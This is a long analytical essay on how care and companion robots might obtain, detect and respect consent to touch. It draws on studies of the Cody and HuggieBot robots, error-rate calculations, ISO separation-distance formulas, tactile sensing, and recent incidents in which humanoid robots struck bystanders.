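Nurses face the same problem. In medical ethics, consent expresses respect for a patient's autonomy, but in practice it seldom comes down to a single question. A nurse giving a bed bath says what she will wash next, watches for signs that the patient is uncomfortable, and may come back later if he turns away. This fits Sarathy and colleagues' view that consent often shapes an entire interaction. Handling consent this way is hard even for trained staff when the patient has dementia. Haklidir cites a 2023 study of healthcare staff on this point, *Working in a gray area* by Östlund and colleagues.

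#### A person with dementia

Suppose a resident with dementia agrees in the morning to a wash after lunch. That afternoon, she doesn't recognise the robot and pulls her gown tight. Consent is legally valid only if the person has capacity, the mental ability to make the decision. If the robot stored capacity as a fixed yes or no, it would either rely on her morning agreement or treat none of her answers as valid.

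Berzuk and colleagues cite work by DiPaola and Calo, who argue that vulnerability changes with circumstances. This is a reason to have permission expire within minutes. But even consent given moments ago may be mistaken, for example if the user takes the robot for her daughter.

A confused person's consent can justify touching her only if it is informed and free, but her refusal is a reason to stop even if it is neither. The robot can therefore obey her refusal and leave a nurse to decide whether she needs washing anyway.

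Existing studies offer limited guidance because researchers usually have to recruit people who can consent to take part. *Co-STAR* (2026) tested a robot that leads mental exercises in the homes of nine people with dementia. All nine had enough capacity to consent, and their caregivers also consented where applicable. Each participant had the robot for a week and was supposed to use it daily, but they completed only 31 sessions in total, ranging from none to eight per person. These counts show that agreeing to a week with a robot is a poor predictor of what someone will do on a given day, though they don't show why people skipped sessions.

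#### A child

Berzuk and colleagues discuss a study in which an autistic boy spent about 15 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid. A parent who wants such a robot at home usually has to accept the company's terms or go without, and may feel unable to refuse if the child needs help. The child may regard the robot as a friend, which makes it harder for him to turn down a hug.

A parent's signed permission for a robot to hug a child doesn't show whether the child wants a hug now. A reasonable rule would require both the parent's permission and the child's willingness, and let the child's refusal override the parent's permission. This rule would give less protection to a child who says yes to please the robot.

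#### A visitor

A neighbour who drops in has not agreed to anything. The HRI Value Compass' *Privacy* page raises this problem for data collection, because a robot may record bystanders who never consented. Sarathy and colleagues prefer the term "interactants" for the people around a robot because many of them are not its users.

A permission rule works well here because the robot has no recorded permission to touch the neighbour, so it must not touch her. The rule is too strict only when she holds out her hand, since formally asking before a handshake would be absurd.

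#### Someone who depends on the robot

A man who cannot wash himself and has no other help can refuse the robot only by staying dirty. If he says yes, the record won't show whether he was willing or had no choice.

Sarathy and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a taxi passenger says nothing while the driver takes her through an area she associates with past trauma. The law might accept her silence as apparent consent. They think the driver should notice her reluctance and consider another route, though they find the law unclear on whether he has a duty to offer one.

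The man who needs washing might instead wash his own face, have only his hands washed today, or wait for a human carer. A robot that offers only a full bath or nothing makes refusing harder than it needs to be.

#### An owner who consents for someone else

A son might buy a robot for his father and choose its settings. *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices* (2016) recommends giving guardians or caregivers access to a therapeutic robot's data when its user may have diminished autonomy. It also asks whether all of an elderly parent's children should have access or only the main caregiver. But permission to read the father's data is very different from permission to touch him.

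The standard proposed in China also raises this issue. It would have users confirm intimate contact in advance, and if "user" means the account holder, the son could confirm contact with his father's body.

A relative can sensibly restrict how a robot touches the person it cares for, for instance by ruling out contact with a sore shoulder. If that person permanently loses the capacity to decide, someone also has to arrange their care, as families and guardians already do with human carers. Whoever arranges it can decide whether the person should be washed this week, but the person's resistance still matters when the robot reaches for them.

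### Insufficient or useless

These cases show that a permission prompt is insufficient, though they don't show that it is useless. Sarathy and colleagues similarly call it "insufficient" to treat consent as equivalent to user preferences, but they also suggest giving robots rules that link signs of consent to permitted behaviour.

Berzuk and colleagues take a similar position. They object that calling social robots incompatible with informed consent gives designers little guidance. They recommend that designers be as open as possible about the robot's deceptive features, keep any remaining mismatch away from matters that affect the person's decision, and avoid anything that compromises the person's choice about whether to interact with the robot.

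Lintvedt goes further, arguing that valid consent to AI-driven robots may be impossible to obtain because people cannot understand the robots' intentions and capabilities well enough. She also argues that in many cases consent is not an appropriate basis for using them. But even if a yes cannot fully justify a touch, asking is still useful because the person might say no.

People also seem to want robots to ask before acting. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a study of robotic furniture for older people's homes, participants often wanted the furniture to get explicit confirmation before it moved or closed a drawer. But they welcomed unprompted help in some situations, such as when their hands were full.

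*SRL Proxemics* (2026) studied wearable robotic limbs. Participants allowed the limbs more autonomy in some places but wanted manual control or confirmation near sensitive parts of the body. When a limb came close, they showed less physical arousal, a possible sign of stress, under these rules than when the limb acted with high autonomy. The result suggests that even simple rules for each part of the body can make a robot's approach less stressful, although wearing an extra limb is very different from being washed.

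The survey in *PrioriTouch* also found that comfort with touch varied by body part. Participants looked at a sketch of a soft humanoid and marked which of 37 regions of their body they would be comfortable having it touch. They selected arms and hands most often.

### The engineers' reply

Engineers can accept most of this criticism and still defend a narrow, explicit rule. It doesn't have to capture everything consent means in order to stop a robot from touching people who have said no or were never asked. Haklidir proposes a record that a robot could check:

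C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩

H is the person who consents, A the permitted actions, S the places or body regions, T the period, and E anything explicitly excluded. P records whether the robot may pass the permission to another robot, and is "no" by default. For the walk to the dining room, the record might allow the robot to hold the resident's left forearm from 12:00 to 12:10 and exclude her waist. Haklidir would also require fresh, direct consent before any physical contact with a vulnerable person, however low the robot's estimate of the risk. Nobody has yet tested this proposal on a robot.

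The reply works best for the visitor and for anyone who clearly refuses. It works less well for the father, because the record names who consents but not whom the robot will touch. The son could be listed as H while the body regions are his father's. An engineer could fix this by adding a field for the person touched and requiring the two names to match.

Other problems are harder to fix. Haklidir acknowledges that the system cannot detect whether someone agreed under pressure, and names elder care as a setting where this could happen. The system also doesn't yet handle withdrawal of consent, so a resident who changes her mind after agreeing would need another way to stop the robot.

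Asking more often can make matters worse. A robot that asked separately about 12 parts of the body at each of two daily washes would ask a resident 24 questions a day, and she might soon say yes without listening. Haklidir calls this consent fatigue. The robot would still be following its rule, but her answers would no longer show what she wants.

The record could even be used against her. If she complains that she never wanted the robot to wash her, the company can produce a list of every time she said yes. The list shows that the robot asked and she answered, but not that she was free to refuse. A care home can give her that freedom by having a person available to wash her whenever she turns the robot down.

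## Whether a robot can tell that permission was given, refused or withdrawn

A resident's refusal is effective only if the robot recognises it. If the robot misunderstands her, a permission rule fails whether a runtime enforcer or a learned model applies it, but contact limits still work.

People give, refuse and withdraw permission by speaking, gesturing, changing posture, pulling away or doing nothing. A robot can misread any of these, for different reasons.

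### Speech

A spoken answer can be more specific than any gesture, but the robot has to recognize the words, work out what they mean and identify who said them.

A speech recogniser that drops one word from a short answer can turn a refusal into permission. "Not now" becomes "now", and "I don't mind you watching, but don't touch" no longer forbids touching. A low error rate over long sentences is therefore a poor guide to how often a robot would mistake a refusal for agreement. Recognition also tends to get worse when speech is faint, slurred or halting, as it often is after a stroke or in Parkinson's disease, and distress changes a voice too. The people who most need help with washing and dressing may be the hardest to understand, so a maker would need separate error rates for them.

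The robot also has to identify who spoke. A "yes" from the television or from a visiting son is not the resident's permission. The robot could compare the voice with a stored sample, use several microphones to locate the speaker, or check whose lips are moving. But illness can alter a voice, microphones may not distinguish two people sitting close together on a sofa, and the robot can't see a person's lips while it washes her back.

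A maker can reduce the harm from mistakes about who is speaking by having the robot accept "yes" only from the person it is about to touch but obey "stop" from anyone. If the robot obeyed a "stop" from the television, it would usually just pause briefly, though the pause could be dangerous if the robot was holding someone up.

### What a spoken warning did to people's responses

People can also misunderstand the robot. In *Touched by a robot* (2011), Chen, King and colleagues studied how people respond when a robot touches them and tells them why. They published a longer analysis in *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (2013).

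Each participant lay in a hospital bed in a simulated ward with one forearm bare. Cody, a two-armed robot on wheels, lowered a flat, towel-covered hand onto the forearm, rubbed about 14 centimetres each way and withdrew. Reaching, rubbing and withdrawing each took about seven seconds. The target force was 1 to 3 newtons, and an experimenter sat ready to stop the robot.

The researchers varied what Cody said and when. For job-related touch, it said it was cleaning the participant. For affectionate touch, it said, "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." Cody spoke before the touch for half the participants and afterwards for the rest. This gave four groups of 14, or 56 people. They were students aged 18 to 29, mostly engineers, and half were women.

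The robot touched people the same way in every group, but the stated purpose changed how they felt about it. Ten of the 28 people in the affectionate groups agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, compared with one of the 28 in the job-related groups. Participants also rated the touch as more necessary when it was for cleaning (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than when it was for comfort (2.9).

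Warning participants seemed to make matters worse, although the researchers had expected it to help. Participants who heard Cody speak before touching them reported more arousal, meaning they felt more agitated. They also reported less positive emotion and a stronger wish that the robot had not touched them, but only the difference in arousal remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 11 measures.

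This result is weaker evidence against asking permission than it first appears, because Cody spoke first but went ahead without waiting for an answer. In the affectionate version, the "warning" did not mention touch. The analysis found no sign that the effect of speaking first depended on the type of touch, but with 14 people in each group it could easily have missed such a difference.

The later analysis suggests that the voice was part of the problem. Three participants who had heard the warning wrote that it startled them, and one described a "thundering voice". Yet 15 of the 56 participants said they would have liked some warning, including 11 who had not received one.

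Chen and colleagues also measured the electrical conductance of the skin on participants' fingers, which rises with arousal. In the 40 people with usable data, it rose by a similar amount at the robot's first action, whether that was speaking or reaching out. The approaching arm may therefore have served as a warning in the groups that heard nothing beforehand. Conductance rose again during contact in every group, so the warning did not remove the body's reaction to the touch.

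The researchers recruited 63 students, all native English speakers, and afterwards asked each one what Cody had said and why it had touched them. Six gave wrong answers, and the researchers excluded them from the results. So roughly one in ten healthy young adults in a quiet room misheard the robot or misunderstood why it touched them. If people misunderstand a robot's question this often, some of their answers will be about a different touch from the one it intends.

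The evidence since then does not settle whether warnings help. A study by Nakagawa and colleagues from the same period found that people worked longer at a dull task, and thought a robot friendlier, when it stroked their hand, but the study compared touch with no touch. The Heidelberg walking trial compared different holds with older people, but its robot announced every hold. A maker would have to test a quiet question, followed by a pause for the answer, with the people who will use the robot.

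### Stepping forward for a hug

A robot can also ask aloud and infer the answer from the person's movement, as does HuggieBot, a padded, heated robot from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Stuttgart. *In the Arms of a Robot* (Block, Seifi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the way the robot invites a hug changed between two versions.

HuggieBot 2.0 started a hug when the person pressed a key or when its depth camera saw the person walking towards it. It asked "Can I have a hug, please?" only afterwards, too late for the question to affect whether it started. HuggieBot 3.0 detects someone nearby, lifts its arms and asks the same question. It then waits as long as necessary and closes its arms only when the person starts walking forward.

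A step forward is a good signal of agreement because people seldom take one by accident when a robot is in front of them with its arms out. It also takes time, so the person can stop halfway. The 16 people who tested HuggieBot 3.0 rated the naturalness of this invitation 6.9 out of 10 on average.

The participants were an easy group to test, however. They were 22 to 38 years old, and more than 80% said they enjoyed hugs. IEEE Spectrum points out that they had signed up for a study of robot hugs and were paid. In a care home corridor, someone walking towards the robot may only want to get past it. A person in bed or in a wheelchair may be unable to give the signal.

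Agreeing to a hug also doesn't specify where the robot will put its hands. Seven of the 32 people who tested HuggieBot 2.0 complained that it put a hand too close to their neck or on their buttocks. HuggieBot 3.0 therefore estimates a person's height and adjusts its arms, and participants rated the appropriateness of its hand placement 8.4 out of 10.

#### The rules on consent

The researchers summarise their work in eleven design rules, two of which deal directly with consent. Rule 4 requires a robot that starts a hug to invite the person and wait for them to walk forward, "to ensure a consensual and synchronous hugging experience". Rule 6 requires the robot to detect reliably when someone wants to be released, wherever their arms are. Rules 5 and 7 cover fitting the hug to the person's size, position and height, which affects whether the hug is what the person expected.

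Rule 11, by contrast, recommends that the robot occasionally rub, pat or squeeze the person unprompted, so that it seems "alive and caring". The participants enjoyed this, but a strict permission rule would require the person's consent to each new kind of contact.

### Pulling away

Rule 6 goes back to the first HuggieBot. In Block and Kuchenbecker's *Softness, Warmth, and Responsiveness Improve Robot Hugs*, 30 people tried 12 hugs each and preferred the robot to let go as soon as they were ready. *The Six Hug Commandments* (2021) tested HuggieBot 2.0 with 32 people, at eight hugs each. Their opinion of the robot improved when it used touch sensing to adjust the embrace and time the release.

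HuggieBot senses withdrawal in two ways. An air chamber in the back of its torso, where most people put their hands, loses pressure when they let go. The robot also monitors the torque in its arm joints, which rises when someone leans back against its arms. The robot opens its arms if it detects either signal, so the person can leave even if one sensor fails to detect the attempt.

The torque threshold determines how hard someone has to push to be released. After people in pilot tests complained about the effort, the team reduced it from 60 newton-metres to 20 during an ordinary embrace and 40 while the robot was rubbing or patting. Half a metre from the joint, those three values correspond to forces of 120, 40 and 80 newtons. Even 40 newtons, roughly the weight of four kilograms, could be a lot for a frail person leaning backwards. A lower threshold would be easier for that person, but the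 robot would also release more people who had only shifted their weight.

HuggieBot 3.0 also cannot respond to a request for release while it performs a squeeze of fixed length. Its fixed gestures took about two seconds in the earlier tests, which may seem long to someone who feels trapped. Better sensing would not fix this, because the delay comes from a programming choice.

Block and colleagues describe tests by Campbell and Yamane in which people gave a robot an "air hug", holding out their arms without touching it. Without the expected signal, the robot could not detect when to let go, and an experimenter had to free the user. The same failure might occur if a person freezes or has arms too weak to hold on.

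#### Telling one touch from another

People also signal through small touches, such as tapping the robot's arm to say "enough". HuggieBot 3.0 uses a microphone and a pressure sensor to classify contact as holding, rubbing, patting or squeezing. Its classifier was 88% accurate on recorded data and averaged 85.9% with 16 new participants. Accuracy was above 86% for 11 of them but only 53.5% for one, who pressed lightly when asked to squeeze and whose body movements registered as rubbing. The robot uses simple thresholds instead of the classifier to decide when to let go, so these figures don't measure how well it detects a wish to leave. This design is sensible because missing an attempt to get away matters much more than misreading a pat.

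Light contact is difficult to sense in other inflatable robots too. *Blower-Powered Soft Inflatable Joints for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* describes a hugging robot whose internal air pressure rises when someone touches it and falls when they leave. A tap was hard to detect from the size of the pressure change alone.

Training a robot on more examples might help, but people touch different parts of a robot in different ways. In *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot* (Ren, Eldardeer and colleagues, 2026), 32 people touched the humanoid iCub to express eight states, including anger, comfort and a wish for attention. On the robot's arm, the touches for different states differed mainly in how the hand moved, while on its torso they differed mainly in how hard people pressed. People also touched the same body part differently depending on whether they could choose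 where to touch or the researchers had restricted them to that part.

A robot that had learned to recognise an annoyed push on its forearm might therefore miss one on its chest. The eight states did not include refusal, so it remains unclear how people would express it by touch. During a bath, the person may also have only one hand free, which restricts her much as the experiment did.

### Silence and stillness

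A robot can learn little about permission from a person's silence and stillness, because the person may be content, asleep, frightened or too polite to object. In the Cody experiment, the researchers asked participants to lie down again for a repeat after the first touch, and all 56 let the robot touch them. But 11 of them had just agreed that they would have preferred it not to touch their arm. A robot that took a still arm as permission would have recorded those 11 as willing.

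Their cooperation does not prove that they objected to the second touch. They had volunteered for an experiment and may have wanted to finish it. However, their average positive emotion fell from 27.6 to 22.9 on a scale from 10 to 50.

When a person holds on without moving for 1.5 seconds, HuggieBot 3.0 usually responds with more contact. It picks its next action at random, with a 57% chance of a squeeze, 22% of a rub, 10% of a pat and 11% of staying still. These odds, which the researchers derived from participants' ratings, suit someone who has just walked up for a hug. But a person who has frozen in discomfort would produce much the same sensor readings as one enjoying a quiet hug.

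It is safer for a robot to treat silence as a refusal before it begins a touch. Once contact has started, constant questions would be intolerable, so the robot has to treat silence as permission to continue for a while. It can limit that period by pausing at natural breaks, such as before it moves from someone's arm to their back.

### Showing where the touch will land

People can refuse more easily if they know what is about to happen. Charles Kemp, a co-author of the Cody experiment, said in a Georgia Tech (2011) announcement that researchers had so far concentrated on making healthcare robots safe and effective, but that the robots would also have to communicate their intentions.

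*Mirror Skin* (Wagmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a display on the robot's surface that shows where a touch is intended and who will begin it. If the robot intends to put its hand on a person's upper arm, a live image of that upper arm appears on the robot's hand. An outline marks the exact target, and a small portrait of the robot indicates that it will begin the contact. If the robot is inviting the person to touch it, the portrait shows the person instead. A blue light travels from the robot's chest towards the image to draw attention to it.

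The researchers built the system in virtual reality and chose these features with seven robotics and design experts. They tested it on 12 people aged 22 to 31. Each participant faced a virtual robot 72 times, pressed a button as soon as they understood what it intended, and named who would begin the touch and which body parts it would involve. The possible targets were the left and right palms, forearms and upper arms.

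| What the robot did | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Moved its arm and looked at the target | 81.9% | 5.12 seconds |
| Showed the mirror image without moving | 96.9% | 2.29 seconds |
| Showed the mirror image while moving | 94.1% | 2.93 seconds |

The higher accuracy makes a yes more meaningful. When the robot only moved and looked, participants were wrong about the touch nearly one time in five. They found it especially hard to tell which of the neighbouring parts of the arm the robot was going to touch. Someone who misread the movement might agree to a touch on her forearm and be touched on her upper arm instead.

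The faster response gives her more time to object. Cody's hand took about seven seconds to reach the forearm. If a person needs 5.1 seconds to understand where such a hand is going, under two seconds remain for her to say no and for the robot to react. If she understands in 2.3 seconds, nearly five remain. Because the mirror image also works before the robot moves, the robot could show it, wait for an answer and only then reach out.

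These times come from young people who had learned what the display meant and were trying to answer quickly. Wagmann and colleagues have not built the display on a physical robot, and they note that older people and people with impaired vision may find it harder to read. Some participants also had trouble when the robot's body hid the image or a curved surface distorted it. The display would be little help to someone lying face down for a back wash.

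The study did not test refusal either, because the virtual robot always stopped before contact. The researchers suggest a later version could let the robot turn away a person's hand from a sensitive part of its body. For consent, it is more urgent to let a person reject the touch shown on the robot's hand, by covering the image or pushing the hand away.

### What a small error rate adds up to

Suppose that a robot asks to touch someone 20 times a day, that she refuses 10% of these requests, and that the robot mistakes 2% of her refusals for agreement. These figures are illustrative. The number of unwanted touches in a year is

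20 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 365 ≈ 15

A fleet of 100,000 such robots would make about 1.5 million unwanted touches a year. If each robot made no other mistakes, it would still handle 99.8% of requests correctly, because its owner accepts most of them. A maker could truthfully advertise that figure even though each robot touched its owner against her will more than once a month.

The result is proportional to each number in the formula. Reducing the misreading rate to 0.2% would still leave about 150,000 unwanted touches across the fleet. HuggieBot's classifier misread about 14% of gestures, and a robot that misread refusals that often would touch each person against her will about 100 times a year. Refusals may be easier to read than pats and rubs, but a maker would have to measure that.

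#### Asking twice

The robot could ask for confirmation whenever it thinks it has heard a yes. If its errors on the two answers are independent, it would misread both refusals 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time. Unwanted touches would fall to about one per robot every three and a half years.

The robot's errors on the first and second questions are probably not independent. If it misheard a slurred answer because the television was on, the speech will be just as slurred and the television just as loud a moment later. If half the refusals it misreads once are misread again, asking a second time only halves the number of unwanted touches.

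A robot could also ask again only when it is unsure. The last row of this table assumes that the robot repeats 10% of its questions, including 80% of those where it misread a refusal, and that errors in the second reading are independent of errors in the first.

| Procedure | Questions a day | Unwanted touches per robot per year | Across 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 20 | 15 | 1.5 million |
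| Confirm every yes, independent errors | 38 | 0.3 | 29,000 |
| Confirm every yes, half the errors repeat | 38 | 7 | 730,000 |
| Confirm only unclear answers | 22 | 3 | 320,000 |

Confirming every yes adds about 18 questions a day, nearly all of them to someone who has already answered clearly. It also makes the robot less helpful, because it can miss a genuine yes each time it asks. If it misses 5% of them, she goes without about 0.9 wanted touches a day when it asks once before each touch, and about 1.8 when it asks twice.

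The larger risk is consent fatigue. In this example, she refuses 730 touches a year, and a second question prevents at most about 14 unwanted ones. If the extra questions lead her to accept, out of habit, 2% of the touches she would otherwise have refused, they cancel that benefit.

The robot can avoid much of this burden by checking for a second signal of a different kind. After a spoken yes, it could hold out its arm and wait for her to take it, as TIAGo Pro did in Heidelberg. If the robot mishears her because of a television, it is unlikely to also falsely detect a hand on its wrist, so the two errors should seldom coincide. She also has no extra question to answer. Her grip can show that she still gives permission during the touch if the robot continues only while she holds on, much as HuggieBot lets go when people take their hands off its back. For someone who cannot grip, the maker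 would have to find another movement that she can make and stop at will.

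## Whether a robot can avoid touching people by accident

A robot can understand a refusal and still accidentally bump into the person who gave it. Suppose a resident has told the robot to leave her alone, and it is putting towels on a shelf above her bed. Its plan includes no contact with her, so a runtime enforcer would not block it.

A companion robot that is trying not to touch a woman in bed could still do so by accident. Her hand may be under the blanket where the robot leans on the mattress. She may sit up into the path of its arm. Its elbow may swing out and hit her while its head camera points at a shelf. A remote operator may tell it to stop, but if the command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels another 10 centimetres. A two-legged robot may also fall on her.

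### Keeping enough distance to stop

Industrial robots avoid such contact through speed and separation monitoring. The robot keeps measuring its distance from people and slows or stops before anyone is too close for it to stop in time. ISO/TS 15066 provides a formula for that distance, which Hartmann and colleagues report is now in a binding annex of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

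S_p is the distance the robot has to keep. S_h is how far the person could move while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the possible errors in locating the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards her at 0.5 m/s. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a halt. Its total sensing error is 0.1 metres, and C is zero.

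S_h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m

S_r = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m

S_s = ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 m

S_p = 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.1 ≈ 0.87 m

Nearly three quarters of this distance comes from the person's movement. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is a constant from ISO 13855, a standard on placing safety sensors. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that this standard uses 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. The following table varies the example but keeps the robot's braking rate and sensing error the same.

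| Situation | Person's speed (m/s) | Robot's speed (m/s) | Required distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She walks towards the robot | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| She throws out an arm | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.03 |
| She walks, and the robot takes 0.3 s to react | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.29 |
| She walks towards a slow robot | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| She leans forward in her chair towards a slow robot | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

When a robot hands someone a cup, its fingers may be less than 10 centimetres from hers, which is closer than any distance in the table. The robot could hold out the cup, stop, and let her reach for it, since a stationary robot needs no stopping distance. But it cannot wash, dress or steady her without moving while it touches her, so speed and separation monitoring cannot govern close care. Tech Briefs quotes a similar objection about humanoids in general, whose main value is their ability to go out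 and touch things.

A robot can still use the method in the rest of the room, for example while carrying laundry past someone, and then rely on force limits once it has permission to come closer.

#### Choosing the numbers

The required distance depends heavily on how fast engineers assume the person will move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculated it for a small industrial arm and assumed that people would approach at no more than 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. If the arm brakes evenly, the paper's figures give about 0.35 metres, or about 0.53 metres at the standard walking speed. An older person may rarely exceed 0.8 m/s, but might when stumbling.

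Engineers must also use the robot's longest possible reaction time, not the average. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that safety standards require them to include worst-case processing times and hardware faults. If a neural network usually detects a person within 0.1 seconds but occasionally takes 0.3, the robot must always keep the 1.29-metre distance shown in the table.

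These values also change after the robot leaves the factory. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, payload, floor surface, wear and dirty sensors among the causes. In its example, the robot reacts 60 milliseconds more slowly, brakes less hard and locates people less precisely. The required distance grows by 0.956 metres to about 2.86 metres, and weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of that. Staying 2 metres away was enough before the change, but afterwards it is 0.86 metres too close. In a home, a heavy laundry basket and a wet floor could have a similar effect.

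#### One distance for a whole person

Engineers should in principle calculate a separate distance between each moving part of the robot and each part of the person. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* describes this approach but treats the person as a single rigid body. That is reasonable when somebody walks into a robot's workspace, but less so when a woman in bed keeps her body still and lifts a hand towards the robot's elbow.

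*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds the separation rule into a control barrier function that predicts how close the person and robot will get while the robot stops. The prediction assumes the person's acceleration stays constant during that time and relies on the margin C to cover jerky movements. An engineer designing a care robot would have to set C high enough for people who startle or have tremors, which would keep the robot even further away.

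### Sensors on the robot's surface

During close care, the robot's arm and the bedclothes often hide the person from its cameras. Sensors on the robot's surface can detect what the cameras miss. Tactile skin registers contact, and proximity skin detects objects a short distance away.

Tactile skin detects a person only on contact, so the robot has to move slowly. In the worked example, the arm travels 12.5 centimetres between detecting someone and stopping. With tactile skin, it would push against the person over that whole distance unless they moved away. At 0.1 m/s with the same braking, it would stop within 1.3 centimetres, which thick padding could absorb.

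Proximity skin lets a robot move faster. In *Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing* (2019), Erickson, Clever and colleagues used electrodes that detect a nearby limb, even through a gown or wet cloth. They also cited an earlier robotic skin that could sense a hand 17 centimetres away. With that range, the arm in the example would stop 4.5 centimetres short of a person who kept still. If she leaned towards it at 0.2 m/s, she would cover 8 centimetres before it stopped, and they would touch.

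#### Telling a person from a table

A care robot constantly rests its arms on tables, mattresses and bed rails. It will keep stopping if it treats every contact as contact with a person, but it may lean on someone if it mistakes a thigh for part of the mattress.

A robot often cannot tell a person from an object by pressure alone, because a padded armrest and a forearm can push back with similar force. Capacitive sensors respond more strongly to a body than to dry wood, but a metal bed rail or a basin of water can also produce a strong signal. The robot could combine several kinds of evidence, such as warmth, movement and a map of the furniture. When these conflict, it should assume that it is touching a person, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than leaning on someone.

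*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* describes a related problem in factories, where vehicles and other robots enter a robot's workspace. A robot that can tell these machines from people can work faster. A care robot has to tell a person from the chair she is sitting in while touching both.

#### How much skin a robot needs

In *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human–Robot Interaction*, Crowder, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how people touched a virtual robot and used the recordings to calculate what sensors a real one would need. Designers usually work in the opposite order, choosing a tactile skin first and then finding out what it can recognise.

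Crowder and colleagues put twelve people aged 19 to 67 in a virtual living room with Reachy, a humanoid robot from Pollen Robotics. The participants wore a headset and vibrating gloves, and were asked to use touch to get the robot's attention, steer it away from a puzzle on the floor, move it out of their way, correct it when it sorted balls wrongly, and thank it for a cake. They touched its shoulders, upper torso and grippers most. When they thanked the robot, they also touched its head, hands and back. The researchers recommend covering the whole robot with skin or, if that is impossible, starting with the shoulders, upper torso and grippers.

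Another 18 people performed eight gestures, such as tapping, pushing and stroking, up to 20 times each on the robot's arm and on its torso, producing 5,520 recordings. Using the arm recordings, the researchers simulated skins with 50 different sensor densities and tested how well two programs could identify the gestures. Accuracy rose quickly as they added sensors, then levelled off at about one sensor per 1.3 square centimetres. It was much worse at densities of one sensor per 4.8 square centimetres or lower.

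A humanoid with 1.5 square metres of surface, roughly that of a small adult, would need about 11,500 sensors at the finer density and about 3,100 at the coarser one. A robot that only has to stop when it bumps into someone can probably manage with even fewer, because it needs to detect contact but not identify a gesture. Gaps between sensors would matter more, since a fingertip could fit into one.

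Their priorities may not suit accidental contact either. Participants chose where to put their hands, and people usually choose a robot's shoulder over the underside of its forearm, but the forearm is likely to hit someone first during a bed bath. Pushes and taps still appeared in four of the five scenarios, so skin on the shoulders could help a robot detect a person trying to keep it away.

The simulated skin detected contact but not its force, so it could not distinguish a sleeve brushing past from a trapped hand. The study tracked only people's hands, but an accident can involve any part of the body. Crowder and colleagues have not yet tested their recommendations on a physical skin.

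### Robots that hit people in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent incidents involved robots performing at public shows rather than providing care. Nobody has reported that any of these robots had a rule about touching people.

In early June 2026, a Unitree G1 humanoid wearing a clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* cites a report in Shanghai Daily that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained that staff reacted slowly. According to Enikos.gr's *Βίντεο*, the robot was doing martial arts moves in front of children and parents when it spun round, kicked the boy at the end of the turn, staggered back and carried on with its routine.

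It is still unclear why a humanoid robot kicked a small child during a public demonstration. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". Futurism's *Robot in Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Small Child* suggests that someone was controlling it remotely. TechRadar's *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* explains that such robots usually combine remote control with stored moves, and concludes that somebody miscalculated.

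If these accounts are right, the robot performed its kick correctly and nothing stopped it when a child was within reach. A permission rule would not have applied, because the robot was kicking at the air. A separation check before each kick could have prevented the accident.

Other incidents began with a fall. Earlier in 2026, another G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd and thrashed on the ground, bloodying a man's nose, according to Futurism. NDTV describes a robot that tripped at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May and threw kung-fu kicks near the other performers. It says the number of people confused the robot, but gives no evidence. The humanoid that fell at the World Robot Conference in Beijing also thrashed on the ground. A robot might do this if its software keeps running its balance control or routine after a fall, though no maker has confirmed this. A robot that detects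 a fall should stop its routine and limit the force in its limbs.

A Unitree H1 nearly headbutted a spectator at a Chinese festival in 2025. In an AlterNet article on the incident, robotics researchers point out that users steer the H1 with a handheld joystick. They warn in ScienceAlert that operators often lack training and may react too late. This is a reason for a companion robot to detect nearby people itself, even when someone is steering it.

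We can't tell from these incidents how often robots hit people, because nobody has published how many hours robots spend near the public. Makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths, according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*. But the G1 weighs only about 32 kilograms, and the article reports that some larger humanoids approach 200 pounds (91 kg).

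### Why a two-legged robot cannot simply switch off

After the Beijing incident, Bhargava called in a Mint column for a physical off switch on home robots that cuts power to their motors without depending on Wi-Fi. This works for a robot arm on a fixed stand, because its brakes hold it in place. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so it is likely to fall when they lose power.

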